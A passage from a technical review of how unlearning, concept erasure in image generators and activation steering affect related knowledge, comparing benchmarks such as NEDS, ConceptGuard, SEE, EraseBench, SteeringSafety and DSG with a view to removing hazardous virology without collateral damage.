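NEDS removed the most targeted knowledge and little of what the model should keep. But the model scored higher on the retained facts after NPO than before unlearning. Unlearning is unlikely to have taught it new facts about Einstein, so the score probably also reflects how the model words its answers. On Mistral-7B, NEDS and NPO were about equally good at removing the knowledge tested by direct and chained questions. NEDS preserved more of the facts the model should keep (0.84 against 0.72), while NPO did better on reversed questions.

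The retained facts provide little information about siblings. They share the target's subject, but their objects lie more than three links from the target's object, and their relations are of an unrelated kind. For example, Einstein's birthplace can be a retained fact when the target is his prize, but another of his awards cannot. This rule prevents retained facts from revealing the target, but it also excludes the facts most likely to be damaged.

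RWKU, an older benchmark about 200 public figures, tests close neighbours of the target. NEDS lowered the target score by 29 points and the neighbour score by 33, from 90.7 to 57.7. Gradient ascent lowered the target score by 18 points and the neighbour score by 5. The retain set for the NEDS run came from general tests of ability instead of neighbouring facts, which may explain part of the drop on neighbours.

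The researchers also tested how much the choice of anchors matters by replacing 80% of them with unrelated entities. The score on retained facts barely changed (0.88 to 0.89), which they took as a sign of robustness. But the model had hardly forgotten anything in those runs, with direct scores of only 0.06 to 0.09, so the results do not show whether well-chosen neighbours protect a model during a thorough removal.

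A graph of human knowledge may also miss some of the facts that an edit could affect. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) attributes the side effects of edits mainly to correlations inside the model, which can differ from the links people would draw.

### One concept with harmful and legitimate uses

In the tests described so far, the target and the facts to keep are different pieces of knowledge. *ConceptGuard* (Kale and Harris, 2026) instead pairs harmful and legitimate uses of the same concept. The researchers took harmful prompts and replies from a public dataset and had GPT-5 label the concept in each, such as encryption or social engineering. GPT-5 then wrote a harmless question and answer about the same concept. The benchmark has 2,583 such pairs across 68 concepts. It leaves out subjects they considered inherently malicious, such as bioterrorism.

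They first trained each model on both halves of the pairs, then applied unlearning to the harmful half with the harmless half as the retain set. A language model graded the answers, and the main score is

contextual separation = helpfulness on harmless questions − harmfulness on harmful ones

A model that answers nothing scores about 0, and so does one that answers everything equally well. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

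| Model | Harmfulness | Helpfulness | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on both halves | 0.65 | 0.59 | −0.06 |
| then GradDiff | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| then SimNPO, a simpler form of NPO | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.24 |
| then UNDIAL | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| then RMU | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Trained on harmless answers and refusals | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Trained on harmless answers only | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.62 |

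GradDiff suppressed harmful answers best of the four unlearning methods but lost most of the helpfulness. RMU best balanced suppression and helpfulness, with half the separation of the model that never saw the harmful replies. Among Qwen-2.5 models, RMU's separation rose from 0.26 at 3B to 0.53 at 32B.

A model that should forget birds but remember a sibling category such as fish can, in principle, lose one and keep the other, because the facts differ. In Kale and Harris's benchmark, a harmful and a harmless question about encryption may need the same facts and differ only in purpose. A method that erases encryption altogether fails the harmless half of the test, while a model that keeps all its knowledge can do well by refusing the harmful requests. Training on refusals beat every unlearning method on this benchmark, but Kale and Harris include it only as a reference because it was not designed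 to remove knowledge. The benchmark is therefore a good test of selective behaviour, but a high score does not show that the model has lost any knowledge.

The style of the replies may also have made the task easier. GPT-3.5 wrote the harmful replies and GPT-5 wrote the harmless ones, so a model could partly learn to tell their styles apart.

Some concepts were much harder to separate than others, and the difficulty depended on the model. Automation was among the three worst-separated concepts for all four unlearning methods on Llama, but among the three best-separated for three of the four on the smallest Qwen model. A difficulty ranking from one model would therefore be a poor guide to another.

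### Consistency against specificity

Consistency means that linked facts change together, and specificity means that facts outside the target stay the same. In editing, the two rarely conflict, because the new fact usually determines what the linked facts should become. Removal is harder, because facts outside the target may be enough to reconstruct the removed fact.

Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, built a benchmark from an invented network of 100 people, with 400 family relationships and 48 rules of inference. In one case, the target is the fact that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross. The model also knows that Wyatt's father is Xavier Ross and that Camila's husband is Xavier Ross. One of the rules is

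(X, husband, Z) and (Y, father, Z) → (X, child, Y)

With Camila as X, Wyatt as Y and Xavier as Z, the two other facts restore the target. To prevent this, the model must also forget either the marriage or Wyatt's father, although neither is the target. Wu and colleagues call a set of facts *minimal* if removing all of it blocks every route to the target and removing any less does not. They then score a method against the minimal set that it comes closest to removing:

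recall = share of the minimal set that the method removed

accuracy = share of all other facts that it kept

If the model contained only these three facts, removing the target alone would give a recall of 0.5 and an accuracy of 1. Removing all three would give a recall of 1 and an accuracy of 0. Removing the target and either the marriage or the father would score 1 on both, and logic does not determine which of those two facts to remove.

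The full network has many more routes. In their search, the researchers found between 6 and 17 different minimal sets for over half of the facts. They tested four unlearning methods on four models, removing one fact at a time. The methods either failed to reach high recall or lost more than 20% of the unrelated facts.

More recent models have the same difficulty. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* removed 100 facts about Harry Potter characters from Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B, with three different forget sets. The first contained only the targets, and the second added every supporting fact that a search had found. The third added a *minimum cut*, the cheapest set of supporting facts that breaks every route found, where the cost of each fact is the model's confidence in it. These are the results for NPO with a retain term:

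| Forget set | Qwen: routes weakened | Qwen: nearby answers unchanged | Gemma: routes weakened | Gemma: nearby answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets only | 0.56 | 95% | 0.39 | 93% |
| Targets and all supporting facts | 0.95 | 61% | 1.00 | 20% |
| Targets and minimum cut | 0.88 | 89% | 0.58 | 84% |

The nearby answers concern facts within three links of the target, excluding the supporting facts, so changes to these answers are collateral damage. On Gemma, closing nearly every route changed four-fifths of the nearby answers. The overall MMLU score barely reflected this damage, moving by less than 1.5 points in all six runs.

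The minimum cut was a good compromise on Qwen, but on Gemma it left many routes open. The cut also depends on the penalty assigned to removing each fact. The model's confidence in a fact is easy to measure, but it does not show how useful the fact is. A penalty based on confidence would be low for textbook virology that the model knows only weakly, even if many medical students need it.

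## Image generators: erasing a category, one member or a close neighbour

Image generators give the most direct test of how removing one concept affects its parent, sibling and child concepts, because pictures make these relations much clearer. Every red car is a car, every car is a vehicle, and anyone can see whether an image contains one. Before testing a removal from a language model, researchers have to decide how one fact depends on another.

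A text-to-image *diffusion model* starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture remains. A text encoder turns the prompt into vectors, and *cross-attention* layers let each region of the picture use information from the relevant words. *Concept erasure*, the image counterpart of unlearning, alters the model so that it no longer draws a chosen object, person or style but still draws everything else. Most methods change the weights, and some intervene while the picture forms, much as steering does.

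### Erasing one object

Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, built the Side Effect Evaluation (SEE) benchmark on an explicit tree. They sorted 79 everyday objects from MS-COCO, a collection of labelled photographs, into 11 categories such as vehicles, animals and furniture. A prompt can also give the object's size, colour and material. Each attribute has three options and can also be left out, which gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 prompts per object, from "car" to "small red wooden car", and 5,056 in total.

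The researchers applied six erasure methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4, a public model from 2022, and generated four images per prompt. To check whether each image contained the requested object, they used CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, and three models that answer questions about pictures. When the target is "car", all 64 car prompts should fail and every other prompt should still work.

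The original model generated the right object about 92% of the time, as measured by CLIP. After erasure, prompts that should have failed still produced the right object in 23% to 34% of cases, depending on the method. Accuracy on prompts that should have been unaffected fell to between 53% and 67%. UCE, which computes new cross-attention weights from a formula, preserved the most accuracy on these prompts, and SPM, which adds small blocking modules, preserved the least.

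Saha and colleagues found that erasing a concept most damaged the concepts close to it, whether they measured closeness by the similarity of the text vectors or by the number of differing attributes. With four of the methods, erasing "cup" cut accuracy on cups from 92% to 10% or less, and on wine glasses from 91% to between 41% and 47%. In one set of example images, a model with "blue couch" erased could no longer draw a blue chair.

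Closeness cannot explain the whole average, though. When the target is "cup", the other 78 objects include bears, trains and toothbrushes, so an average loss of 25 to 39 points means that many distant objects suffered too. Other tests have found much more local damage. In *Erasing More Than Intended?* (2025), which introduced the benchmark EraseBench, three methods erased "cat" and left houses and hot air balloons untouched. These are CLIP's accuracies in per cent:

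| Prompt | Relation to "cat" | Original | UCE | ESD | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | Target | 100 | 47 | 14 | 5 |
| Kitten | Child | 100 | 73 | 29 | 2 |
| Tabby | Child | 99 | 56 | 38 | 5 |
| British Shorthair | Child | 90 | 64 | 47 | 14 |
| Lynx | Sibling | 94 | 69 | 75 | 12 |
| Tiger | Sibling | 100 | 90 | 94 | 27 |
| Panther | Sibling | 84 | 68 | 42 | 15 |
| House | Unrelated | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

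An ideal method would bring the first four rows to zero and leave the rest unchanged. Receler brought those four rows close to zero but severely reduced accuracy on the siblings. ESD, which fine-tunes the model away from the target, halved accuracy on British Shorthairs, a breed of house cat, and also on panthers. It hardly affected tigers, perhaps because a panther looks more like a large black house cat than a tiger does.

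The compound prompts in SEE may account for some of the difference between the two benchmarks, since a picture of a small red wooden train can go wrong in more ways than a picture of a house. EraseBench's unrelated group here is also small, with only two objects. In a third study, *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025), erasing one concept at a time damaged mainly related concepts, which supports the local pattern. Erasing one concept can also harm a second more than erasing the second harms the first, which a distance that is the same in both directions could not predict.

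### Erasing a whole category

Saha and colleagues also erased the categories themselves. A model that has lost "vehicle" should no longer draw cars, buses or bicycles, because these are its children. They prompted the altered models for the children and asked CLIP whether the category was still present in the picture. High numbers here mean that the erasure failed:

| Category erased | Original, % | After erasure, range over six methods, % |
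|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 96 | 92–95 |
| Outdoor | 91 | 89–93 |
| Animal | 93 | 90–95 |
| Food | 94 | 88–94 |
| Furniture | 97 | 89–97 |
| Appliance | 91 | 88–91 |
| Sports | 88 | 81–85 |
| Accessory | 92 | 75–82 |
| Electronic | 86 | 79–81 |
| Kitchen | 95 | 59–66 |
| Indoor | 86 | 57–62 |

The study's text reports that eight categories scored 80% or more with every method, but its scores support this for only seven. Accessories and electronics scored below 80% with some methods, and kitchen and indoor objects scored well below 80% with all six. The kitchen and indoor categories are poor tests of nesting because they name places rather than kinds of object. An image of a fork on a plain background might count as a successful removal of "kitchen" even though the model can still draw forks.

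After a true category such as "vehicle" was erased, the models stopped drawing anything recognisable as a vehicle when the prompt said "vehicle", but they still drew bicycles when it said "bicycle". Even adding a colour to the prompt could bring back the erased category. After the erasure of "bird", the example images for "red bird" still showed a bird. Erasing the members of a category seems to require naming them. Erasing all the variants of an object, such as "red couch" and "large couch", one after another removed the object more reliably than erasing them all at once.

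A likely explanation is that many methods change what a word leads to but leave the model able to draw the thing. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) distinguish this avoidance from destruction of the knowledge by searching for an artificial input vector that could bring the target back. After erasure with UCE, the target appeared in 4.4% of images when the prompt named it and in 71.2% when they used the vector. After gradient ascent, it appeared in 0.6% of images in both cases.

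More thorough removal did more damage to unrelated concepts. Classification accuracy on them was 75% after UCE and 52% after gradient ascent. It was also about 53% after STEREO, which searches for inputs that make the model produce the target again and suppresses the whole region they span. STEREO's removal was less complete than it seemed, because the target still appeared in 21% of images when the original model carried out the first 10 of 50 denoising steps and the STEREO model did the rest.

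### Attributes that move to another object

Erasure can also spoil a picture even when the model can still draw everything in it. Saha and colleagues erased an object, such as a couch, then prompted the models for that object with an attribute, alongside a second object, as in "a large couch and a donut". In *attribute leakage*, the attribute is applied to the second object, so the donut comes out large.

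The original model made this mistake in 35% of images. After erasure, the rate rose to between 52% (UCE) and 61% (SPM). For the couch and the donut, it rose from 32% to between 74% and 83%. The attention maps suggest why. In a picture of a wooden bench and a bird, the word "wooden" originally acted on the bench's region. After the bench was erased, the word acted on the bird, and the model drew a wooden bird.

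Saha and colleagues report that size leaks most. After erasure, it leaked in 67% to 76% of images for the four methods they broke down by attribute, but it had already leaked in 55% of the original model's images. Colour leakage rose from 20% to between 46% and 50%, so on average erasure changed colour leakage the most. Judging size is also more subjective than judging colour, because a picture of a single donut gives little to compare it with.

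Leakage is collateral damage that a test of single objects would miss. The model can still draw a donut or a bird, but it combines them wrongly with the rest of the prompt.

### Overlap inside the model

Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, argue that some damage to neighbours is unavoidable because related concepts share space inside the model. They treat a concept as the region that its prompts occupy in the activations of one cross-attention layer, widened by a margin ρ. The *entanglement coefficient* of a target t is the share of its region that other concepts also occupy:

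κ = volume(region of t that overlaps other concepts) / volume(region of t)

A κ of 0 means that none of the target's region overlaps with its neighbours' regions, and a κ of 1 means that all of it does. The researchers estimate κ from samples because the space has too many dimensions to compute the volumes directly. They run the same 50 prompts for each concept, changing only the concept's name, and record the activations halfway through denoising. The estimate is the share of the target's activations that lie within a distance ρ of at least one neighbour's activation, where ρ is the median distance between two of the target's activations.

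From κ they derive a lower bound on damage:

γ ≥ κ · (1 − ε) / L

Here ε is the highest probability that any prompt still produces the target, γ is an upper bound on the average distance that the activations for other concepts move, and L is the most that the probability of drawing a concept can change per unit of movement. A prompt that always produced a horse before erasure must now do so with probability at most ε, so its activation has to move by at least (1 − ε)/L. If other concepts occupy a share κ of the same region, their activations will move too.

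That last step relies on two strong assumptions. The first is that the edit moves everything in the region, whichever prompt put it there, but a method that reacts to the word "horse" could in principle leave donkey prompts alone. The second is that prompts for other concepts land in the shared region at least a fraction κ of the time, which is hard to believe of a model that can draw thousands of things, most of them nothing like a horse. The bound is therefore a weaker guarantee than the paper's title suggests, and the case for it rests mainly on the measurements.

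To measure damage, Wang and colleagues divide the accuracy on each neighbour after erasure by the accuracy before it and average the results. They call this *neighbour preservation*, and 100 means no loss. The clearest trend came from STEREO, which removed the target almost completely every time:

| Target | κ | Neighbours | Neighbour preservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Castle | 0.27 | Fortress, palace, citadel, keep, manor, cathedral | 31.96 |
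| Cat | 0.77 | Kitten, lynx, leopard, tiger, cheetah | 27.60 |
| Horse | 0.81 | Pony, mare, donkey, stallion, foal, zebra, mule | 14.71 |
| Bear | 0.82 | Grizzly, panda, polar bear, koala, cub | 13.75 |
| Dog | 0.89 | Puppy, labrador, husky, beagle, retriever | 1.81 |

The dog's neighbours are all dogs themselves, so the fall from 31.96 to 1.81 is weaker evidence than it seems that overlap drives collateral damage. A model that has forgotten dogs should not be able to draw a labrador, so 1.81 is close to what a developer would want. ESD scored 93.51 on the same measure, so it left the puppies and huskies almost intact.

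Cats and castles make a fairer comparison, because most of their neighbours are siblings. Cats have nearly three times the overlap of castles, yet neighbour preservation differs by only about four points. The researchers later added snakes, fish, trees, butterflies and cars. Preservation, averaged over four methods, fell from 65.0 for snakes (κ = 0.37) to 58.8 for cars (κ = 0.83), but the neighbours were again mostly children, such as cobras, oaks and sedans. Overlap may well predict damage to siblings, but these averages cannot show whether it does, because they mix siblings with children.

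The same problem affects the main comparison of 13 methods. On average over the five main targets, no method kept the target out of more than 90% of images while preserving more than 80% of its neighbours. For dogs, a method could meet both thresholds only if the model stopped producing dogs when prompted for "a dog" but still produced beagles.

Some of the damage to true siblings was avoidable. SEOT, which alters the text vectors at run time, kept castles out of 98% of the images for prompts that named them and preserved 98% of accuracy on the neighbours, while STEREO preserved only 32%. SEOT was less thorough with indirect prompts, which mention things like moats and drawbridges but not the castle. The original model drew a castle for 9.5% of those prompts, SEOT for 6.5% and STEREO for none. A developer who cares only about direct requests could therefore have avoided nearly all the damage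 to palaces and cathedrals. Blocking every kind of prompt would have meant accepting more damage, though perhaps not as much as STEREO caused.

The coefficient depends on the model and the stage of denoising. For castles, it is 0.77 early in denoising, 0.27 halfway through and 0.20 near the end. In SDXL, a later version of Stable Diffusion, it is 0.72. The order of the targets varies less than the values.

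### Choosing a replacement

Many erasure methods teach the model to respond to the target as it would to some other concept, the *anchor*. Developers have often used the same anchor for every target. *SELECT* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) varied only the anchor for each of ten targets. Anchors that overlapped with the target did the least damage to other concepts but left much of the target in place. Unrelated anchors removed more of the target but did the most damage to both near and distant concepts. Sibling concepts that exclude the target's defining features gave the best balance, on average, between removing the target and preserving other concepts.

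The choice of anchor mattered more for broad targets than for narrow ones. To find which layers carried the erasure, Zhang and colleagues put an erased model's cross-attention layers into the original model one at a time. A few layers accounted for most of the erasure of "corgi", and results were consistent across anchors. The erasure of "dog" was spread across more layers and the results were less stable, which fits the difficulty of erasing whole categories in SEE.

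Their method, SELECT, uses one sibling as the anchor and adds others to the list of concepts to protect. A language model proposes the siblings, which is probably easier for a dog breed such as corgis than for a field of science. Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026), in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, instead use a small set of retained concepts to correct the target's direction before removing it. They argue that existing methods harm neighbours by treating what identifies the target and the visual structure it shares with others as a single signal.

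### Erasing many members of one category

Damage to a category becomes a practical problem when a developer erases many of its members. Tu, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy* that a model gradually gets worse at drawing "a person" as they erase more celebrities from it. Each celebrity has distinctive features, but all of them have a face and a body, and repeated suppression erodes these shared features.

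Their remedy begins by grouping the targets. CLIP measures how similar the targets are, a clustering algorithm sorts them into groups, and a language model names the parent of each group, which the researchers call its *supertype*. Jays, macaws and bald eagles go under "bird", for example. The method then trains one small module for each group instead of one for each target. At a given layer the output becomes

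output = W·h + A·B·h

where h is the incoming text vector, W the original weights, and A and B two small matrices. Training lowers the attention that the targets' names receive in the parts of the picture where the targets appear, and keeps the rest of the picture normal.

Tu and colleagues design B to protect the parent. They collect the text vectors of descriptions of the parent, find the vectors' main directions, and build B from directions at right angles to those. They then freeze B and train only A. If h is a vector for "bird" that lies along the parent's main directions, B·h is zero and the output is still W·h. The module can therefore respond to what distinguishes a macaw from other birds but not to what they share. The geometry of nested concepts similarly splits a child into its parent and a refinement. A final step merges the modules into one set of weights by approximation, so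 the protection is no longer exact.

One test of SuPLoRA erased 30 objects, 30 celebrities and four sexual terms together. The model then drew a recognisable version of an erased object in 4% of images, against 9% for MACE, a strong earlier method. Accuracy on 100 objects meant to be kept was 65%, against 51% for MACE. The original model's accuracy on those 100 objects was about 97%, so SuPLoRA still lost about a third of it.

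The quality of the parent is a CLIP score for how well the pictures match prompts such as "bird" or "person", where higher is better. An ablation compares four versions of the module:

| Version | Parent score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary module, both matrices trained | 25.19 |
| B random and frozen | 26.08 |
| B built to protect the parent, then trained | 25.22 |
| B built to protect the parent and frozen | 26.21 |

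Most of the gain comes from freezing B. A random frozen matrix, with no information about the hierarchy, accounts for 0.89 points of the 1.02-point improvement, and building B around the parent adds the other 0.13. Restricting how much the module can change seems to matter more than giving it information about the parent. The comparison doesn't include the unaltered model's score, so it is unclear how close 26.21 is to normal for pictures of birds and people. Using a separate module for each target instead of grouping them lowered the score only slightly, to 25.98, and took four times the storage.

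Erasure also damaged concepts that share no parent category with the target. When Tu and colleagues used MACE to erase 10 objects, accuracy on the kept objects was 93%. When they erased 10 celebrities as well, it fell to 81%. With SuPLoRA, the same addition lowered it from 93% to 87%. Protecting each target's parent and siblings would not prevent this kind of loss, which seems to come from the total amount of change to the weights.

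### What may carry over to language models

The result that transfers best to language models is that a method can block the name of a category and miss its members. A language model that no longer responds to "virology", for example, might still explain a particular virus. Rinberg and colleagues suspected something similar when language models failed the hazardous questions but still answered questions on the nearest topics. As in image generators, thorough removal did damage in the language experiments, most of it from removing the last few harmful answers.

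The separate text encoder is a reason for caution in applying these results to language models. An image model can lose the link between a word and a picture while both remain intact, whereas in a language model the words of a question and the facts that answer it pass through the same layers. Attribute leakage depends on the link between words and regions of a picture, and has no obvious equivalent in answers to exam questions. But the encoder is not the only source of entanglement. Wang and colleagues found no overlap between their targets and neighbours in the text encoder of FLUX, a newer image model, yet erasing dogs, cats or castles from FLUX cut neighbour preservation to between 36% and 41%, while unrelated concepts stayed above 95%.

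Visual similarity is the larger difference between image and language models. A cup and a wine glass have similar shapes, and *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) warns that erasure guided by reference images may suppress unrelated concepts that share a shape or pose with the target. Facts have no shape, and their nearest equivalent is shared vocabulary, which may link quite different pairs of subjects. Knowing which sibling concepts are at risk in an image model therefore helps little in predicting which medical subjects are at risk in a language model.

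These studies removed objects, celebrities, artistic styles and sexual content, not hazardous science. A classifier can usually recognise such targets in a single picture. With dual-use virology, a model could lose the ordinary facts, their dangerous combinations or both, and evaluators would need to ask many questions about virology in general as well as the target to tell which.

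## Steering: side effects measured while the model runs

Steering does not change a model's weights, so researchers can measure side effects by testing the same model with the intervention on and off. They have done this far more often for behaviour than for knowledge. In a typical study, steering changes how often a model refuses requests, flatters the user or brings up some theme. Only a few studies steer a model to stop it from answering certain questions correctly, which is what suppressing dual-use virology would require, and nearly all of them use sparse autoencoders (SAEs).

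Side effects on a model's behaviour are a poor guide to side effects on its knowledge. Steering can make a model more flattering while leaving it able to explain how a vaccine works. A model can also stay polite after losing its knowledge of virology.

### Spillover between behaviours

The broadest measurements of behaviour come from Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, a benchmark they first released as *SteeringControl*. They steered Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B with five methods. The targets were two forms of bias, two forms of hallucination (contradicting a supplied text and making unsupported claims), and refusal, which they suppressed to see how easily it gives way. They then tested the models on 18 datasets, which also cover flattery, moral judgement, political views and reasoning. Their measure of side effects is

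spillover = √( average over the other datasets of (score with steering − score without)² )

They call this quantity entanglement, but it measures changes in behaviour, not shared structure inside the model. Squaring the changes prevents gains on one dataset from cancelling losses on another. The average can still hide a large change on a single dataset. If the score on one of 16 datasets moved by 40 points and the others did not change, spillover would be only 10.

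Scores for social behaviours, such as flattery and needlessly prolonging a conversation, fell most, by up to 76%. Suppressing refusal lowered scores on common-sense morality by up to 26%. Steering against hallucination moved one model's political answers 25% to the right and another's 28% to the left. Reasoning hardly changed, with spillover below 2% in every case. The reasoning tests include school-level and expert-level science questions, so they are the benchmark's closest thing to a test of knowledge. It seems that steering a behaviour can leave factual knowledge mostly intact. The benchmark doesn't include steering away from a whole field of science, which is a different intervention.

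Steering the same target with different methods can have different side effects. When Siu and colleagues steered Llama against unsupported claims, one method also reduced contradictions with supplied texts and another increased them, though both improved the target by roughly half. Side effects therefore depend as much on the particular vector as on the concept it represents.

The researchers also tested two ways of limiting spillover. Their standard procedure discards any setting that changes the model's predictions on ordinary instructions by more than a fixed amount. Without that filter, steering refusal and hallucination worked better, but spillover often more than doubled. *Conditional steering* applies the vector only when the prompt's activations resemble a reference vector. For refusal, it kept the stronger effect of unfiltered steering, with spillover close to the filtered level.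 It worked badly for bias because the bias questions were so similar to the ordinary prompts used for calibration that the vector was applied too often. Ordinary virology could likewise trigger a condition meant to detect dual-use virology.

### Steering towards concepts

Concept steering is closer to the problem of nested concepts, because its targets are themes and not habits. AxBench, a benchmark from 2025, has 500 such targets. The model answers an ordinary instruction while an operator steers it towards a concept, and a language model grades the reply from 0 to 2 on whether it expresses the concept, C, whether it still addresses the instruction, I, and how fluent it is, F. The overall score is the harmonic mean

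O = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

which is zero if any grade is zero. A fluent reply that fully expresses the concept but only loosely addresses the instruction gets 3 / (0.5 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.5.

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does Steering Break Your Model?* that AxBench measures side effects only by relevance and fluency. They built a wider test, SteerScope, which adds MMLU, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness and other measures, for a total of eleven. They compared 23 methods, including ordinary prompting and fine-tuning, on two sizes of Gemma 2. Any steering method that expressed the concept more strongly than a well-written prompt also caused more side effects on average.

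These are some results for the smaller model, with each method set to the strength that gave it its best overall score. All changes are on the scale from 0 to 2.

| Method | Concept gained | Relevance lost | Fluency lost | Relevance lost in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written for the concept | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.47 |
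| A-PSR, learned steering at all layers | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.58 |
| Difference of average activations | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.61 |

The usual recipe for a steering vector, shown in the last row, had the weakest effect on the target and the largest loss of fluency. Methods that learn the vector by training generally did better. The last column averages over Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish prompts, where 11 of the 13 methods in the comparison lost more relevance than in English. The effect on the target mostly carried over to these languages, so a developer who checked only the target would not notice the extra loss of relevance.

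SteerScope cannot show what happened to a concept's siblings, because Yang and colleagues ran 20 MMLU questions for each concept and reported a single accuracy. If the questions are a fair sample of MMLU, there is about one virology question for every four concepts. Also, the models were pushed toward a concept, so a wrong answer may not mean that knowledge was damaged. A model pushed to mention birds in every reply might get a question about fish wrong because it is distracted, even if its knowledge of fish is intact.

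### Testing whether features separate related things

SAEs should allow finer control, because each feature ideally stands for one thing. *SAEBench* (2025), the standard collection of tests for SAEs, includes one with an explicit sibling structure, *targeted probe perturbation*. Researchers take several classes from one category, such as different professions, and train a probe for each, which is a simple classifier that recognises the class from the model's activations. They then switch off the features that matter most to one probe and compute

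score = damage to the target's probe − average damage to the other probes

A high score means that the features for one profession can be removed without disturbing the others. This is a small-scale test of whether removing one concept affects its siblings, though a probe measures only whether a class is recognisable, not what the model knows about it.

The test is unreliable. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran it five times on the same SAE. When the test switched off 50 features, scores averaged 0.094, and two single runs would have to differ by 0.083 for the difference to be meaningful. When it switched off 500, scores fell as the SAEs received more training, which would imply that an untrained SAE separates siblings better than a trained one. Chanin recommends against using the test to evaluate SAEs.

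RAVEL, short for Resolving Attribute–Value Entanglements in Language Models, is steadier. It tests different attributes of one entity. In the example from *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025), an intervention should change where the model places a city while leaving its answer about the city's language alone. The score is an average of two parts, as *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) explains:

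RAVEL = (cause + isolation) / 2

*Cause* measures how well the chosen attribute changes, and *isolation* measures how well the others stay the same. In *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026), one group of SAEs for Gemma-2-2B scored 0.698 on cause and 0.736 on isolation, far from fully separating even simple facts about places. Chanin found the combined score highly repeatable, but could not check it against known features because computing the score requires a real language model.

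It is debatable whether a city's language should stay the same when its country changes, since a knowledge-editing test might count a change of language as a correct consequence. RAVEL also leaves out parent and sibling concepts. It can test whether a virus's family is separable from the disease the virus causes, but not whether one virus is separable from another.

SAEBench's unlearning test is closest to the problem of hazardous knowledge. It filters the WMDP biology questions in the same way as Farrell and colleagues did. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) lists very low scores for a group of SAEs, between 0.002 and 0.034, where higher is better. Those SAEs had roughly 840 to 1,400 features active at once, which is not very sparse, so they may be poor candidates for selective removal. SAEs with fewer active features have done better in studies devoted to unlearning.

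### Suppressing features for hazardous biology

In 2024, Farrell and colleagues showed that clamping biology features to negative values made Gemma models fail WMDP questions, whereas switching the features off did nothing. With 10 or more features, clamping removed about as much knowledge as RMU. It did more damage than RMU to performance on other multiple-choice questions, but less to the prediction of ordinary web text.

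To test whether the features' own directions mattered, they also kept the rule for when to intervene but steered along the directions of randomly chosen features. In Gemma-2-2B, much of the forgetting disappeared. In the older Gemma-2B, the random directions worked just as well, which suggests that the intervention disrupted the model's processing without removing anything specific to biology.

Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, blamed the side effects on pushing at every token where a feature fires, whatever the rest of the text is about. Their method, Dynamic SAE Guardrails (DSG), first classifies the whole prompt. It works in these steps:

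1. Score each feature by its average squared activation on the forget texts and on the retain texts.
2. Keep the features with the highest ratio between the two scores (the top 5% for biology), and from those take the ones most active on the forget texts, usually 10 to 20.
3. For each retain text, compute the share of tokens on which at least one chosen feature is active. Set the threshold at the 95th percentile of these shares.
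4. When a new prompt exceeds the threshold, clamp all the chosen features to a large negative value on every token. Otherwise leave the model alone.

By construction, about 5% of the retain texts trigger the intervention. On Gemma-2-2B, the comparison used only questions that the original model answered correctly in every order, so all scores began at 100%. Each method ran at the setting that removed the most biology while keeping at least 99% of the MMLU score:

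| Method | WMDP biology | Selected MMLU subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Farrell and colleagues | 59.2 | 99.0 |
| RMU | 50.0 | 99.5 |
| DSG | 29.6 | 99.3 |

DSG lowered accuracy on the target to near the 25% expected from guessing, with almost no loss elsewhere. But the subjects used to test for side effects were history, geography, computer science and human ageing. Farrell and colleagues chose these subjects because they have nothing to do with biology, and Muhamed and colleagues kept them. When Muhamed and colleagues removed hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, they replaced computer science with biology, so the test again left out the subject nearest the target.

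Muhamed and colleagues also built a version of DSG without any forget or retain texts. They searched public descriptions of SAE features for "Biology", took the 20 most relevant features and tried different thresholds. This version also beat RMU, even though features chosen for biology in general don't indicate where dual-use virology ends. A method that blocked all of biology could therefore do well on this pair of tests.

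DSG did face close neighbours in another experiment, on a benchmark called MUSE. The researchers trained Gemma on text about Harry Potter, then tried to remove knowledge from the novels while keeping knowledge from a fan encyclopedia about the same characters and places. These are the scores on questions about each:

| Method | Novels (target) | Fan encyclopedia (neighbour) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 33.9 | 35.3 |
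| Gradient ascent | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| GradDiff | 21.6 | 23.7 |
| RMU | 32.6 | 37.1 |
| DSG | 1.8 | 37.1 |

Gradient ascent destroyed both the target knowledge and its neighbour, RMU removed almost nothing, and DSG separated the two almost perfectly. This is the strongest evidence that a gate can distinguish closely related material. But DSG had an advantage here that it lacked in the biology test, because the retain texts used to set its threshold came from the neighbour itself. A comparable test for a medical student's questions would set the threshold on ordinary virology texts, whereas the biology test used general Wikipedia articles. Novels and encyclopedias also differ in style, which may have made them easier to tell apart than two papers on viruses.

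### Making the suppression permanent

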